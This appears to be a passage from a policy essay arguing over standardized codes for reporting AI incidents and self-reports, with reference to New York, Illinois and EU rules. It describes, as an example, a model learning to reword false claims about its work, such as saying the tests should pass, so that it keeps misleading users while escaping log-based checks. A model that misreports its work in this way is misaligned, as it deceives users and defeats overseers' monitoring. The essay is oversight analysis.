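One argument against standardizing early is that poor categories are hard to remove. From 2028, New York's regulator must publish yearly summaries of critical safety incidents. If it also counted self-reports by code, changing a definition would make new figures incomparable with old ones. The New York and Illinois acts already use the phrase "deceptive techniques" without defining it, so rewording it in both would require two legislatures to act.

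A shared code also gives developers a target. If evaluators count false claims by checking logs, the surest way for a developer to improve its figures is to train the model to stop making such claims. If they count by wording, the model could learn to write "the tests should all pass now" and give users the same false impression. The EU code requires developers to describe the limitations of their safety measures, and gives the example of a related danger, which is training on bad behaviour in a way that makes later instances harder to identify.

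Incident counts also depend on how hard a developer looks for incidents. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million the first time it fails to report an incident, but a developer that never discovers an incident has nothing to report. A developer with better monitoring could therefore report more incidents and appear to have a worse model.

Standardized reports would give overseers the common terms they need to compare models. New York's legislators found that not all developers provide "consistent and sufficient" information, and concluded that standardized disclosures were necessary. Common records would also connect different kinds of oversight work. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, based partly on 25 expert interviews, distinguishes auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. An investigator who found a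 false claim could check the common record to see whether auditors had found it before release.

Delay would make the codes harder to test because visible reasoning is declining. Evaluators can still check many codes against what models write while they work, but they may have less of this writing to use in a few years. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that advances in AI capabilities must not make systems less scrutable. Regulators who accept that principle would need comparable records from successive model versions to know whether developers were following it.

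Most of the objections apply to the codes rather than to the other fields. The model version, native wording, evidence and method would be useful even if every code turned out to be wrong, so overseers could standardize those fields now. They could start with codes for conduct that they can check against logs, and mark any code for an internal state as provisional. A provisional code could expire with the model version on which evaluators last tested it, so a category would drop out unless someone showed that it still worked.
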